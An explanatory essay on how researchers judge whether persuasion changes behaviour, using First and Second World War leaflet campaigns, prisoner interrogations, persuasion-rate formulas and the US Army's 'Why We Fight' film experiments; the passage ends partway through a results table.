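# Measuring whether persuasion changes behaviour, from wartime leaflets to AI

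## What it means to show that a message changed behaviour

Psychological warfare is a military's use of messages to change the morale or conduct of an enemy or a population. Soldiers shortened the name to psywar, and armed forces now mostly call it psychological operations, or PSYOP. The practice is ancient, but armies first organised it on a large scale in the First World War, when cheap printing, balloons and aircraft let them drop millions of leaflets over enemy trenches. Jacobson (2005), in *Minds Then Hearts*, a history of American psywar in Korea, traces much of the officer corps' long distrust of it to the fact that commanders could see the damage from an artillery barrage but usually had nothing to look at after a leaflet drop.

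If an army drops a million leaflets on enemy troops and a thousand men surrender, the leaflets caused at most a thousand surrenders. But the thousand includes men who were starving, men with Allied troops on three sides of them, and men who never saw a leaflet. The leaflets could have caused nine hundred of the surrenders or none, and we can't tell which from the two totals. Researchers who test whether a conversation with an AI system leads people to sign a petition or give money must also work out how many people acted because of the conversation, but they have much better tools for doing so.

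### From delivery to action

For a leaflet to produce a surrender, it must reach a soldier, who must then notice it, understand it, believe it, decide to surrender and do so. Some soldiers drop out at every step. Suppose, as an invented example, that leaflets land within reach of 1,000 soldiers and that half of those remaining complete each later step. Then 500 notice the leaflet, 250 understand it, 125 believe it, about 62 decide to surrender and about 31 do so.

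First World War leaflets could fail at nearly every link. Jacobson reports that some American flyers dumped theirs as soon as they were out of sight of the airfield, so the number dispatched overstated the number delivered. German soldiers had orders to destroy any they found. In his wartime letters, published as *Adventures in Propaganda* (1919), Blankenhorn, the captain who ran the American leaflet section in France, describes trying to work out what a soldier under such orders would still keep and carry, and choosing a menu. Getting soldiers to believe the leaflets was harder. Eberhard Demm's encyclopedia article *Propaganda at home and abroad*, in 1914-1918-online, notes that many Germans distrusted the promises of comfortable captivity because they had heard of forced labour in African deserts and of Allied troops shooting men who had surrendered. Even a soldier who believed the leaflets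 had few chances to slip away from a static trench, though a war of movement gave him more.

Success at one step in persuasion is weak evidence of success at the next. A leaflet in a prisoner's pocket shows that he noticed it. He may have kept it because it persuaded him, or because he thought a surrender pass would be useful in case he had to surrender.

An attitude outcome measures what people say they believe or prefer, while a behavioural outcome measures what they do. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of research on advertising, political campaigns and charity appeals, concentrates on behaviour in the field and leaves out the literatures that rest mainly on self-reported attitudes. It notes that one advantage of experiments on voter turnout is that researchers can check public records to see who voted instead of relying on self-reports. Behaviour is harder to measure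 in psychological warfare. Many campaigns aimed to wear down morale over months, but commanders could not count how many enemy soldiers fired a little less willingly, so they counted prisoners instead.

### The counterfactual and the control group

The counterfactual is what the same people would have done if they had not received the message. Each soldier has two courses of action, one with the leaflet and one without, and only one of them happens. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, sort the people a message reaches by these two courses. The "already persuaded" would have acted anyway, the "never-persuadable" would not act either way, and the "treatment-persuadable" act only if they receive the message. There may also be contrarians, who would have acted without the message but don't act if they receive it.

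The commander wants to know how many of the prisoners were treatment-persuadable, but cannot tell by looking at them, because an already persuaded man with a leaflet in his hand looks the same. One prisoner Blankenhorn questioned in 1918 was a 42-year-old butcher who had spent four years with a gun out in front of his own infantry, with sixteen days of leave. His wife and baby had died, and he had lost 48 pounds. One foggy morning he saw Americans passing on both sides of him, decided not to shoot, and stood up when some called out in German. If he had also been carrying a leaflet, no interrogator could have said how much it contributed to his surrender.

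We cannot know what one man would have done without a message, but we can estimate it for a group by observing a control group of comparable people who do not get the message. Assigning people at random is the best way to make the groups comparable, and the groups have to be large enough to distinguish a small effect from chance. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe two early civilian studies, one without a control group and one with. In 1912 a mail-order advertiser named Shryer published the results of printing a code in each of his classified advertisements and counting the replies that quoted it. He could compare his advertisements with one another, but he could not tell how many customers would have bought without them. Counting the surrender passes that prisoners hand over has the same limitation. In a study published in 1926, Gosnell gave some 3,000 people a card reminding them to register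 to vote and gave 2,700 others nothing. In the first group 42% registered, compared with 33% in the second, so the estimated effect of the card is the difference of 9 percentage points (pp), not the full 42%.

### The persuasion rate

A raw difference is hard to compare across campaigns, because some reach nearly everyone and others almost nobody. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in a 2007 study of Fox News and voting, therefore introduced the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message, and not already acting as it asks, who act because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

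f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here T is the treatment group, which the campaign targets, and C is the control group. The shares of each group that take the action are yT and yC, and the shares that receive the message are eT and eC. The last term, y0, is the share that would act without any message, so 1 − y0 is the share still open to persuasion. Multiplying f by 100 gives a percentage.

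The formula comes from a simple model in which chance decides who receives the message and the same fraction f of the unpersuaded responds everywhere. The share acting in either group is then y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), which is the people who would have acted anyway plus the fraction f of the others whom the message reached. Subtracting the control group's expression from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula. Researchers rarely observe y0 and usually substitute yC, which is safe if hardly anyone in the control group got the message or if the effect is small. The first condition may not hold for leaflets. By Demm's account, British balloons drifted 20 to 100 kilometres and sometimes further, so a regiment meant to be a control could easily have picked up its neighbour's leaflets.

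Take an invented case. Two similar enemy formations have 10,000 men each. Leaflets reach 50% of the men in one and nobody in the other, and 6% of the first formation surrenders against 4% of the second. With y0 at 4%,

f = (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.50 − 0) × 1 / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.042, or about 4.2%.

Counted in men, 600 surrendered where 400 would have without the leaflets, so the leaflets persuaded 200. They reached 5,000 soldiers, 200 of whom would have surrendered anyway. That left 4,800 to persuade, and the leaflets persuaded another 200 of them, or 4.2%.

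This still does not answer the commander, who starts with the prisoners and wants to know how many surrendered because of the leaflets. Jun and Lee define a reverse persuasion rate, which is the share of people who got the message and acted who would not have acted without it. In the example, 400 of the men who received leaflets surrendered, 200 of them because of the leaflets, so the reverse rate is 50%. The leaflets account for a third of all 600 prisoners from that formation. If the commander's thousand prisoners came from a formation like this one, about 333 of them surrendered because of the leaflets. An evaluator could therefore accurately report the effect of the same campaign as 2 pp, 4.2%, 33% or 50%, so readers need to know which measure is being used. All four figures assume that there are no contrarians, men whom the leaflets put off surrendering. Jun and Lee show that if there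 are some, the forward and reverse rates calculated this way become lower bounds, because the contrarians cancel out some of the men whom the leaflets won over.

The persuasion rate depends heavily on exposure, which is often a guess. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the target group received it and 80% were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame and credit in political rhetoric that uses donations as its outcome, reports a persuasion rate for blame of 0.94% assuming full reach, or about 9.45% if the true reach was a tenth of that. An army knows how many leaflets it printed but seldom how many men read one. When exposure is unknown, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that the message reached the whole treatment group and none of the control group, which understates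 the persuasion rate if the assumption is wrong.

A more technical objection is that the usual formula does not in general estimate the persuasion rate of any population, as Jun and Lee (2018) found in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. The abstract of the published version adds that the formula often overstates the true rate. This is because the two halves of the formula can describe different people. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) gives an example from Italian voting in which the formula produces a rate of about 17%. The first half applies only to people whose exposure depended on which side of a cut-off they fell, while the second half applies to a wider group, so 17% is not a valid rate for either group. The mismatch hardly matters when the action is as rare as surrender is in the invented case, because 1 − y0 is then close to 1, but it could matter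 a good deal in an army that is already collapsing.

### Errors that recur

Selection on the outcome means studying only people who did the thing to be explained, such as soldiers who became prisoners. The preface to Blankenhorn's letters cites as proof of success that two out of three Germans captured in the last days of the war had well-thumbed leaflets on them. That would be strong evidence if few of the Germans still fighting had any, but nobody had checked. The prisoner surveys of the Korean War had the same problem.

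Confounding occurs when a third factor, such as military defeat, affects both exposure to the message and the behaviour. The Americans sent their first leaflet over the German lines on 29 August 1918, according to 1914-1918-online, and the British propaganda office at Crewe House produced none for the Germans before 4 September. By then the German army had in effect lost. Leaflets and surrenders both increased that autumn, but the retreat is enough to explain the surrenders. Coordinating leaflets with attacks is good practice, but it makes confounding worse. Jacobson cites an argument by Daniel Lerner, who chronicled the American effort in the Second World War, that the more closely an army ties its leaflets to its attacks, the harder it becomes to tell their effects apart.

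Courtesy bias is the tendency of respondents, especially captives, to give the answer they think the questioner wants. Blankenhorn met prisoners who were sleeping on wet ground behind barbed wire, and wrote that every one of them, if asked, would instantly say that he was content and his treatment was fine. He believed them, and perhaps he was right, since they were out of the war. But he also described a group of the same men jumping to attention because he had stopped to look at them. Prisoners who react that way to a captain are unlikely to tell him that his leaflets were ineffective.

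People can also be sincerely wrong about their own motives. A prisoner who was cold, hungry and frightened may not know which of these made him surrender, or whether the leaflet did. A control group can show how many men surrender when the leaflets are missing and everything else stays the same, although it cannot divide the credit among causes that work together. Linebarger, an American officer who had worked in the field, was therefore too pessimistic in his manual *Psychological Warfare* (1948), where he treated the problem as insoluble even for whole nations. He compared asking whether propaganda or guns did more to make Germany surrender to asking whether a runner owed more to his heart, lungs, legs or head.

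The last error is to let the people who ran a campaign, and whose budgets depend on it, judge whether it succeeded. Linebarger observed that after 1918, former Allied propagandists enjoyed thinking that their cleverness had been decisive. German nationalists were happy to agree, because it let them go on believing that their army was undefeated in the field.

### The First World War as a starting point

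Blankenhorn's section distributed over three million leaflets in the last three months of the war, but its means of judging their effect were rudimentary. Jacobson reports that in interviews in mid-1918, roughly 75% of captured German enlisted men said they believed the leaflets, while a similar share of the officers laughed at them. (If that date and the date of the first American leaflet are both right, the prisoners were judging British and French leaflets.) The section also kept a chart of German morale, which Linebarger describes as an average of factors such as the U-boat situation and "unity in Germany", each with an arbitrary weight. The chart tracked conditions expected to depress Germans rather than how many were depressed. Blankenhorn put more trust in the alarm of the German high command, but the generals' alarm is poor evidence of what their men did. To his credit, he claimed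 little. He thought the immediate effects were uneven, said that no one could express them as a percentage of the victory, and claimed only that leaflets had perhaps given "a little aid" to combat operations. General Pershing, the American commander, held that the psychological effect of American fighting made other propaganda unnecessary. The expeditionary force's own after-action assessment attributed whatever value propaganda had to the length and strain of this particular war, and advised that the army could safely put off organising it in a future one.

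## Leaflets to German and Japanese soldiers in the Second World War

The Allies dropped far more leaflets in the Second World War than in the First. *The POW Will Safely Return!* (Lloydlangston and Lo, 2008) cites the historian James Erdmann's total of 6.5 billion for Europe and the Mediterranean. The staff who wrote the leaflets wanted soldiers to surrender, but their primary mission was to destroy the enemy's fighting morale at home and at the front, according to *Psychological Warfare in the European Theater of Operations* (1945), an army study of the campaign. They couldn't observe morale directly, so they questioned prisoners, of whom there were a great many by 1945. They learned a lot about leaflets this way, but they had no control group.

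### What the analysts accepted as evidence

Martin Herz wrote leaflets and interrogated prisoners for the American Fifth Army in Italy, and later became chief leaflet writer at General Eisenhower's headquarters. Herz (1949), in *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II*, admits that an intelligence officer could hardly ever watch how an enemy unit behaved after receiving a particular leaflet. He and his colleagues relied on six other sources:

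- the number of leaflets that prisoners had on them
- what prisoners remembered of the leaflets and thought of them
- cooperative prisoners' reports of what soldiers behind the German lines were saying about them
- prisoners' detailed accounts of how they had surrendered
- German counter-propaganda that attacked a leaflet or copied it
- captured documents in which German commanders discussed morale.

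All six can mislead. Lloydlangston and Lo quote Paul Leverkuehn, who concluded in 1954 that German leaflets to French troops had succeeded. Part of his evidence was that many French prisoners still had the leaflets. He added that the prisoners showed them to support their claims for preferential treatment, so they had a reason to keep them even if the leaflets hadn't persuaded them.

Enemy counter-propaganda is equally ambiguous evidence of a leaflet's effect. When the Allies landed at Anzio in January 1944, they dropped a leaflet on the main Italian front predicting that the landing would cut off the German retreat. The Germans contained the beachhead instead, and dropped copies of the leaflet on American soldiers to mock them. The leaflet had made an impression on the Germans, but Herz counts it as a propaganda defeat.

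Allied officials also cited the threats and punishments that German soldiers faced for keeping leaflets as evidence that leaflets worked. Lloydlangston and Lo report that Edward Shils, a sociologist who had served in American wartime intelligence, attributed these measures to the Nazis' exaggerated faith in propaganda. The Nazis had grown up with the story that Allied leaflets broke the German army in 1918. If that story made German commanders nervous in 1944, their nervousness isn't independent evidence of the leaflets' effect.

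Daniel Lerner, chief editor of the psychological warfare division, proposed a stricter scheme in *Sykewar* (1949), his book on the campaign against Germany. He adapted the scheme for an essay in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954), an anthology that began as training material for American information officers. Lerner sorted the evidence into four types by how much an analyst has to infer to connect the message to the effect.

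Lerner ranked responsive action highest, meaning behaviour that propaganda explains more plausibly than anything else in the surroundings, such as German troops surrendering at once and exactly as a loudspeaker had told them to. Next came participants' reports of their own reactions, then observers' commentaries, and finally indirect indicators, such as how often other channels in the enemy country referred to a propaganda source. He ranked action above participants' reports because anyone can observe an action, but people may misrepresent their own thoughts, deliberately or not. Unfortunately, he noted, more remote evidence is usually more plentiful. None of Herz's six sources is responsive action. The closest is a prisoner's account of his own surrender, which is a participant's report.

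Lerner's best example comes from Frankfurt, where Allied propaganda told residents to hang white flags from their windows and American troops arrived to find many of them. Lerner thought it safe to infer that residents were responding to the propaganda, because the flags matched its instructions in detail and nobody else had given similar ones. But he warned against assuming that an action is an effect of a message simply because it follows the message and conforms to it. He also warned against what he called displaced inference, which here would mean concluding from the flags that propaganda had changed residents' attitude to surrender. The people who hung out flags in 1945 might have been ready to do so in 1940. If they did change their minds, the cause may have been bombing, rationing or the death of a son in the east.

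Even the narrow inference looks less safe than Lerner believed, because people often hang out white flags when an enemy army arrives, whether or not they are told to. Lerner ruled out the possibility that other instructions had prompted the flags, but not that people were following custom. He would have needed a similar city without the propaganda to estimate how many flags would have appeared anyway.

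Publicists for the campaign were much less careful. A wartime text on Psywarrior's *The United States PSYOP Organization* says there can be little doubt of the value of psychological warfare, because about 80% of the Italian prisoners questioned in Sicily had the campaign's leaflets or had read them. That figure measures exposure to the leaflets, not their effect on behaviour. The text also credits a radio appeal with the surrender of the Italian fleet, although Italy had already signed an armistice.

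### Testing leaflets on prisoners

Prisoners were much more useful as critics of drafts. Early in the Italian campaign, Herz's team received a shipment of leaflets about life in British, American and Canadian prison camps. The pictures showed a Canadian camp that had once been a hotel, a camp orchestra, a well-groomed officer in an overstuffed chair, and men playing billiards. Everything in the leaflets was true, but when the team tested them on German prisoners at Aversa before using them, the prisoners refused to believe them, and the team discarded the whole shipment.

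These prisoners weren't hostile. Many told Herz's team that they would have surrendered earlier if they had known how good conditions were at Aversa, but they didn't believe the claim about billiards, even though it was true. In further tests, Germans laughed at the claim that prisoners got eggs for breakfast, which was also true, and it made them doubt the rest of the message. The team eventually settled on the slogan "It's no fun being a prisoner-of-war!" and presented captivity as grim but tolerable, and better than death.

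This is unusually good evidence because courtesy bias pushes the other way. A captive who wants to please his questioner will praise the leaflet, so one who laughs at it is probably sincere. For the same reason, the friendlier remark about surrendering earlier is much weaker evidence. The men risked nothing by saying it, and it was what an American leaflet writer would have liked to hear.

The safe-conduct pass went through the same process. It told Allied soldiers, in English and German, to disarm the bearer, treat him well and get him out of danger. The first edition dates from the summer of 1944 and the sixth from March 1945. In between, Herz's team made a series of changes in response to interviews:

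- They put the German text above the English, and added a note that the English was a translation of it.
- They added Eisenhower's signature, then printed his name in full because Germans couldn't read the signature.
- They added a note that the pass was valid for one or several bearers.
- They changed the colour from green to red, so that it would stand out on the ground.

Lloydlangston and Lo, whose own example is orange, report instead that the division finally chose green as the most effective colour. Richard Crossman, who directed policy there, suggested that green made the pass look like a dollar bill and so more official. This disagreement over one of the testing programme's simplest results suggests that nobody was running a very formal comparison.

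Interviewers found that German soldiers liked the surrender pass's legal appearance. When one sector received passes without Eisenhower's signature, soldiers doubted they were genuine. In 1944 the Allied headquarters forbade its staff to reproduce the pass on other leaflets, to protect its authority, according to Psywarrior's *Our Favorite Leaflets*. Prisoners also said they didn't know how to surrender without getting shot, so the division printed instructions on the back: lay down weapons, take off helmet and belt, raise your hands and wave a handkerchief or the leaflet.

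These interviews were a sound way to improve a leaflet. If one prisoner had misread a signature, other Germans probably would too, and the team could correct the problem without knowing why he had surrendered. But any edition issued in March 1945 would have looked successful, whatever its colour, because so many Germans were surrendering by then. To learn whether the corrected pass produced more surrenders, the team would have had to compare soldiers who had the sixth edition with similar soldiers who had the first, or none.

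### Shils and Janowitz on why Germans kept fighting

Evidence from prisoners could also help explain why most German soldiers did not surrender. Shils and Morris Janowitz studied this question in "Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II" (1948), using interrogations, captured documents and a monthly opinion poll of prisoners by the psychological warfare staff. Schramm reprints much of the paper.

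Their answer was the primary group, the small circle of comrades, sergeants and junior officers a soldier knew face to face. As long as the group stayed together, fed him, protected him and gave him some standing, he kept fighting, largely regardless of his politics. When it broke up, he thought mainly about saving himself.

The polls showed that believing the war was going badly had little to do with giving up. In a September 1944 survey of 634 prisoners, more than half thought Germany was losing or were unsure of the outcome, but only 5% were worried about anything other than personal or family problems. Of 140 prisoners captured on 23 and 24 December 1944, during the German counter-offensive in the Ardennes, only 35% had heard of the offensive, and 7% thought it significant. Among 53 actual or potential deserters in the Mediterranean theatre, one gave a political reason.

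Hitler was the exception to this indifference. In all but two of the monthly samples from D-Day to January 1945, more than 60% of prisoners expressed confidence in him. His support did not fall to about 30% until the army began to break up. In March 1945, when only a tenth of new prisoners thought Germany had any chance, a third still trusted him. Prisoners had some reason to hide their loyalty from American interrogators, so the true figures may have been higher.

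The fall in confidence is harder to interpret than the level in any one month. Each month's poll questioned different men, and the kinds of soldiers the Allies captured changed as the front collapsed. A stubborn paratrooper captured in Normandy and a straggler captured in the Rhineland might have given different answers even if polled on the same day, so part of the fall could come from the change in who was polled.

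Shils and Janowitz also tabulated which leaflet themes prisoners remembered. Their figures leave out anyone who remembered none, and a prisoner could name several.

| Theme remembered | 15–31 Dec 1944 | 1–15 Jan 1945 | 15–31 Jan 1945 | 1–15 Feb 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good treatment and survival through surrender | 63% | 65% | 59% | 76% |
| Military news | 15% | 17% | 19% | 30% |
| Germany's strategic position is hopeless | 13% | 12% | 25% | 26% |
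| The local position is hopeless | 3% | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Attacks on German leaders | 7% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Number of prisoners | 60 | 83 | 99 | 135 |

They concluded that appeals to survival worked best, at least at catching attention and being remembered, and that ideological attacks on the Nazi leadership had failed even though the Allies had given them a lot of space. This is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks because the interviewers were questioning men who had just been captured. How the Allies treated prisoners suddenly mattered a great deal to these men, and they might well have remembered a promise about it that they had ignored a week earlier.

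Shils and Janowitz had better evidence for messages that told isolated soldiers how to surrender. The Fourth Armored Division reported that its psychological warfare unit, which used loudspeakers mounted on tanks, took more than 500 prisoners in a four-day dash to the Rhine. Investigators studied such missions at first hand and questioned the men who surrendered. The broadcasts told cut-off troops what their situation was, and the Allies arranged a ceasefire so that they could come out. Shils and Janowitz didn't regard this as propaganda in the ordinary sense, since the men already wanted to surrender and only needed to know how to do it safely. Such broadcasts can still change behaviour, because a man who wants to surrender may stay in his hole if he expects to be shot when he stands up.

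It is unclear how much of the result was due to the loudspeaker and how much to the tank carrying it. Shils and Janowitz also judged that leaflets aimed at particular cut-off units did less well than loudspeakers. But the Allies used those leaflets against larger units that were usually more intact and with which they could not arrange a ceasefire, so the difference in results may have had nothing to do with the medium.

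The researchers made only modest claims for the pass and the promises of good treatment. The Allies made these promises widely and kept them, so German soldiers lost their fear of capture by the British or Americans. The researchers thought this may, at most, have weakened any inclination to fight to the death.

### The objection that they underrated ideology

Historians largely accepted the primary-group explanation for about thirty years before it came under attack, as Fritz (1996) describes in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*. Victor Madej argued in 1978 that organisation, training and skill produced cohesion, rather than the other way round. Elliot Chodoff suggested in 1983 that ideology motivated men before combat and loyalty to the group took over once they were in it. Omer Bartov went furthest, arguing that years of indoctrination in school, the Hitler Youth and the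 army itself held the army together in Russia, even though the fighting destroyed primary groups very quickly. Fritz quotes a corporal in Russia who reported 75% casualties in his company in the autumn of 1941 and had only 20 men around him by late October.

Bartov's argument depends on how fast an army can replace its groups. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, heavy losses in the winter of 1941–42 damaged but did not destroy the cohesion of companies in the 253rd Infantry Division, and returning convalescents and new recruits soon restored it. From early 1943, more and more of the recruits were deeply Nazified young men. In such a division, comradeship and ideology supported each other, so it makes little sense to ask which of them kept the men fighting.

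Janowitz had earlier described the same soldiers differently. In *Trends in Wehrmacht Morale*, Gurfein and Janowitz (1946) wrote that the ideology of the average German soldier had remained "singularly steadfast", citing Hitler's hold on more than half the army until March 1945. Two years later, Shils and Janowitz treated devotion to Hitler mainly as attachment to a strong, protective father figure, and called most soldiers apolitical. The dispute is partly about whether trust in Hitler counts as Nazi conviction, and a poll that asked only whether soldiers trusted Hitler can't settle that.

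Shils and Janowitz relied heavily on the fact that prisoners seldom raised political subjects unless an interrogator pressed them. The critics are right that this doesn't show ideology was unimportant to the prisoners. A prisoner in Allied hands had good reason to avoid politics, and people rarely volunteer beliefs that everyone around them shares. Shils and Janowitz's evidence also came mostly from the western and Mediterranean fronts, while Bartov and Fritz wrote about Russia, where the war was more openly ideological.

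Despite this objection, the advice to leaflet writers not to attack Nazi ideology still holds. Attacking it was pointless if it mattered little to German soldiers, and a few enemy leaflets were unlikely to undo it if it mattered a great deal. Herz had reached the same conclusion on practical grounds, since it was far quicker to persuade Germans that they were beaten than that Nazism was evil. The objection does weaken the theory of why the army held out, and therefore the confidence that leaflets would work on any soldier whose group had broken up.

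### Did a third of German prisoners surrender because of a leaflet?

By one estimate, 25–35% of German prisoners surrendered because of a leaflet, but the estimate has no documented sample, date or survey question. Herz had good reason to quote such a figure but does not give one. According to Lloydlangston and Lo, Lerner thought there was too little evidence to prove either that leaflets worked or that they didn't.

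The apparent effect of leaflets depends heavily on the question asked and the denominator used, as a better-documented group shows. Shils and Janowitz describe an intensive study of 150 prisoners taken in October 1944, who had fought very stubbornly. About 98 of them (65%) had seen Allied leaflets, and most of those men said they believed the leaflets. About forty explained what they meant by believing them. Five said that the leaflets had helped them and their comrades to surrender. Seven believed the leaflets but had been powerless to act on them, eight believed them but would never have deserted, and 22 implied that the leaflets had mattered little in battle.

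A publicist could report that most of the men who saw the leaflets believed them, or that 12% of those who explained their surrender said the leaflets had helped. That 12% was five men, who made up about 5% of those who had seen a leaflet and 3% of the whole group. The 5% and 3% are minimums, because some of the men who gave no explanation might also have credited the leaflets. All three percentages are far below 25–35%.

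The results also depend on which prisoners were asked and when. Over the whole western campaign, 60–80% of prisoners said they had seen a leaflet at some point, except when the weather was very bad or the front was moving. If 25–35% of all prisoners had surrendered because of a leaflet, then 31–58% of those who had seen one must have done so. That is hard to reconcile with the October group, though men who surrendered in March or April 1945 might well have said more often that a leaflet had persuaded them, because their units had disintegrated and the war was plainly over.

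A prisoner could be asked whether a leaflet had suggested surrender to him, whether it had helped him surrender, or whether he would have fought on without it. Only the third question addresses whether the leaflet changed his behaviour, and he has to guess the answer. The historian Charles Cruickshank thought that prisoners would have told their captors what the captors wanted to hear. An SS propaganda officer named Fernau complained of the opposite problem with Allied prisoners, who scornfully denied that Nazi propaganda had affected them, which suggests that pride can distort answers as much as courtesy can.

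The best testimony for leaflets that Lloydlangston and Lo repeat comes from Erwin Griesbach, a German corporal who surrendered voluntarily on 26 February 1945. He had been practising English phrases from a leaflet that spelled "I surrender" phonetically, as "Ei Sörrender", in case the enemy surrounded his unit. He told his interrogators that the leaflet made the decision easier by showing a soldier the way. His account is believable, and the leaflet may well have finally persuaded him, but he was already rehearsing his surrender because the military situation had brought him close to it.

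In Normandy, up to 90% of prisoners said they had read leaflets, and the Germans there resisted stiffly with high morale. Surrenders became a flood in the spring of 1945, when exposure to leaflets can't have been much higher than 90%. The obvious thing that had changed was the state of the German army. This doesn't show that the leaflets had no effect in 1945, because a leaflet that can't move a man among his comrades may move him once they are dead or scattered. To separate the two, the Allies would have had to withhold leaflets from some collapsing units and not others, which they had little reason to do while they were winning. American researchers carried the same prisoner interviews, with the same gap, into the Korean War. (Economists later found a kind of control group for German radio, in places where reception was poor.)

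### Captured diaries and the war against Japan

Japanese soldiers rarely surrendered, so analysts had far fewer prisoners to question. On Iwo Jima in early 1945, American forces took only about 200 prisoners during the main battle, from a garrison of some 20,000. The psychiatrist Alexander Leighton ran the Foreign Morale Analysis Division, a group of social scientists in Washington who studied the Japanese for the Office of War Information and the War Department. He and the anthropologist Morris Opler described this kind of work in "Psychiatry and Applied Anthropology in Psychological Warfare Against Japan", which Schramm also reprints. Reports of prisoner interrogations were still one of the division's main sources, and its staff tabulated prisoners' statements to follow Japanese morale. The division also used captured diaries, letters and official documents.

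Leighton's group concluded that Japanese morale, which many Americans assumed was unbreakable, had weak points, including hunger, illness and resentment of officers. Faith in the Emperor was not one of them, and the group advised propagandists not to attack him. Lerner noted that analysts of both German and Japanese morale used loyalty to the leader as an index, but that some men will surrender once that loyalty weakens, others need a further reason, and for others it has little to do with surrender. A diary showing that a soldier still reveres the Emperor is therefore not enough to tell an analyst whether he would surrender.

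Diaries correct two faults of prisoner interviews. The writer didn't know that an American would read his diary, so he wasn't trying to please one. Armies also find diaries on the dead, so analysts could learn something about men who never surrendered. This reduces selection on the outcome but doesn't eliminate it, because the diaries came only from positions that the Americans had overrun and from men who liked to write.

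However, soldiers may have feared their own side's censors when they wrote home. Fritz discusses this problem in German letters from the front. Censors read part of the mail, and criticism of the government could bring a death sentence, but an estimated 40 to 50 billion letters went to and from the front, and many passed unopened. Fritz argues that nobody forced soldiers to praise the regime, so their praise is evidence of real support. This is reasonable, but soldiers who hated the regime had good reason to keep their views out of their letters, so any collection of letters makes the army look more loyal than it was. Interviews with prisoners probably make it look less loyal. A finding is firmer when both sources support it, as they broadly do for German loyalty to Hitler.

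Diaries and letters are little help in measuring a leaflet's effect. A diarist who doesn't mention leaflets may never have seen one, or may have thought it unwise to record that he had. Surrender itself is nearly always missing, since a man seldom has the chance to write about it. People therefore judged even the best-known surrender leaflet in the Pacific by results. It carried the words "I Cease Resistance" to spare Japanese soldiers the shame of the word "surrender". Friedman, a retired PSYOP sergeant major who wrote *The Effectiveness of Psychological Operation Leaflets*, thinks it almost impossible to tell whether a leaflet works. He makes an exception for this leaflet and for the German safe-conduct pass because of what followed them, an inference Lerner had warned against.

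Analysts could have made a rough comparison between prisoners and the dead. If search parties had recorded how often they found surrender passes on prisoners and on bodies from the same unit, analysts would have known whether the men who surrendered were more likely to have one. The comparison would have been imperfect, since some men carried a pass only as insurance and others died before they could use it. But a pass on a body is at least evidence that a soldier received a leaflet and did not surrender, a case analysts could never have found by interviewing prisoners.

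## The US Army's film experiments on its own recruits

During the Second World War, the US Army ran a series of experiments with control groups on its own men in training camps at home. It could give questionnaires to men who had not seen a film, while leaflet writers in Italy and the Pacific had no way to question enemy soldiers who had missed their leaflets.

Early in 1942 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make documentaries explaining to recruits why they were fighting. Capra produced seven, each about 50 minutes long, under the title *Why We Fight*, and hundreds of thousands of trainees saw them. The War Department assumed that the films would teach men facts about the war, and that the facts would make them readier to accept military life and its sacrifices. The Experimental Section of the Army's Research Branch, a team made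 up mostly of psychologists, tested these assumptions. Three of its members, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, published the main results in 1949. *Experiments on Mass Communication* covers tests of the first four films and gives the fullest account of the study of *The Battle of Britain*, which told how the British held off the German air force in 1940.

### How the researchers set up the test

The researchers assigned whole companies, rather than individual men, to see the film or go without. According to Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, the researchers compared companies on traits such as age, region of birth and Army test scores, and paired the most similar ones. Companies were a practical unit to work with, and if they had been split, the men who saw the film would have told the others about it.

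Matching evens out only the traits that someone has checked, whereas random assignment tends to even out all of them. Men in one company also share officers, barracks and rumours, so a thousand men from a few companies are weaker evidence than a thousand picked individually. Lowery and De Fleur treat 6 percentage points as the smallest statistically significant difference. For two groups of about a thousand individually chosen men, the usual threshold would be a little over 4 points. The higher threshold makes some allowance for the resemblance among men in the same company, though perhaps not enough.

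Most of the men, 2,100 at one camp and 900 at another, took part in a before-and-after version. They filled in a questionnaire, half of them saw the film the following week, and all of them filled in a second questionnaire a week after that. The first questionnaire let the researchers check that the film and control companies had started out alike. The control group's second questionnaire showed whether anything else, such as the war news, had changed opinions in the meantime. But asking men about Britain before they see a film about it may make them watch it differently or stick to their first answers. A further 1,200 men took part in an after-only version, which removed that risk by leaving out the first questionnaire.

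The researchers also hid what they were doing. They presented the questionnaire as a general survey of how soldiers felt about the war, and padded it with items that had nothing to do with the film. Because men might wonder why they had to answer twice, the researchers told them that the survey had changed since the first round, and printed REVISED in large type on the new version. Recruits who knew that the Army was testing its own film would have been as prone to courtesy bias as prisoners. For the same reason the men answered anonymously, about fifty at a time in their mess halls, with no officers in the room. (The researchers matched each man's two questionnaires by his handwriting and by details such as age and schooling, so the anonymity was thinner than it looked.)

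### From knowing to wanting to fight

*The Battle of Britain* taught recruits facts very well but did almost nothing to increase their willingness to fight. The table shows some of the items that Lowery and De Fleur report. Its persuasion rates treat giving the answer the film-makers wanted as the action. They also assume that everyone in the film group and nobody in the control group saw the film, which is fairly safe here because the Army decided who attended the screenings.

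| Answer the film-makers wanted | Control group | Film group | Difference | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: German bombers missed British planes on the ground because the British had scattered them | 21% | 78% | 57 pp | 72% |
| Opinion: determined British resistance prevented a German conquest | 48% | 70% | 22 pp | 42% |
| Opinion: the heavy bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer England | 43% | 58% | 15 pp | 26% |
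| Motivation: would rather join the fighting overseas than serve in the United States | 38% | 41% | 3 pp | 5% |
| Motivation: unconditional surrender of the enemy is important | 60% | 62% | 2 pp | 5% |

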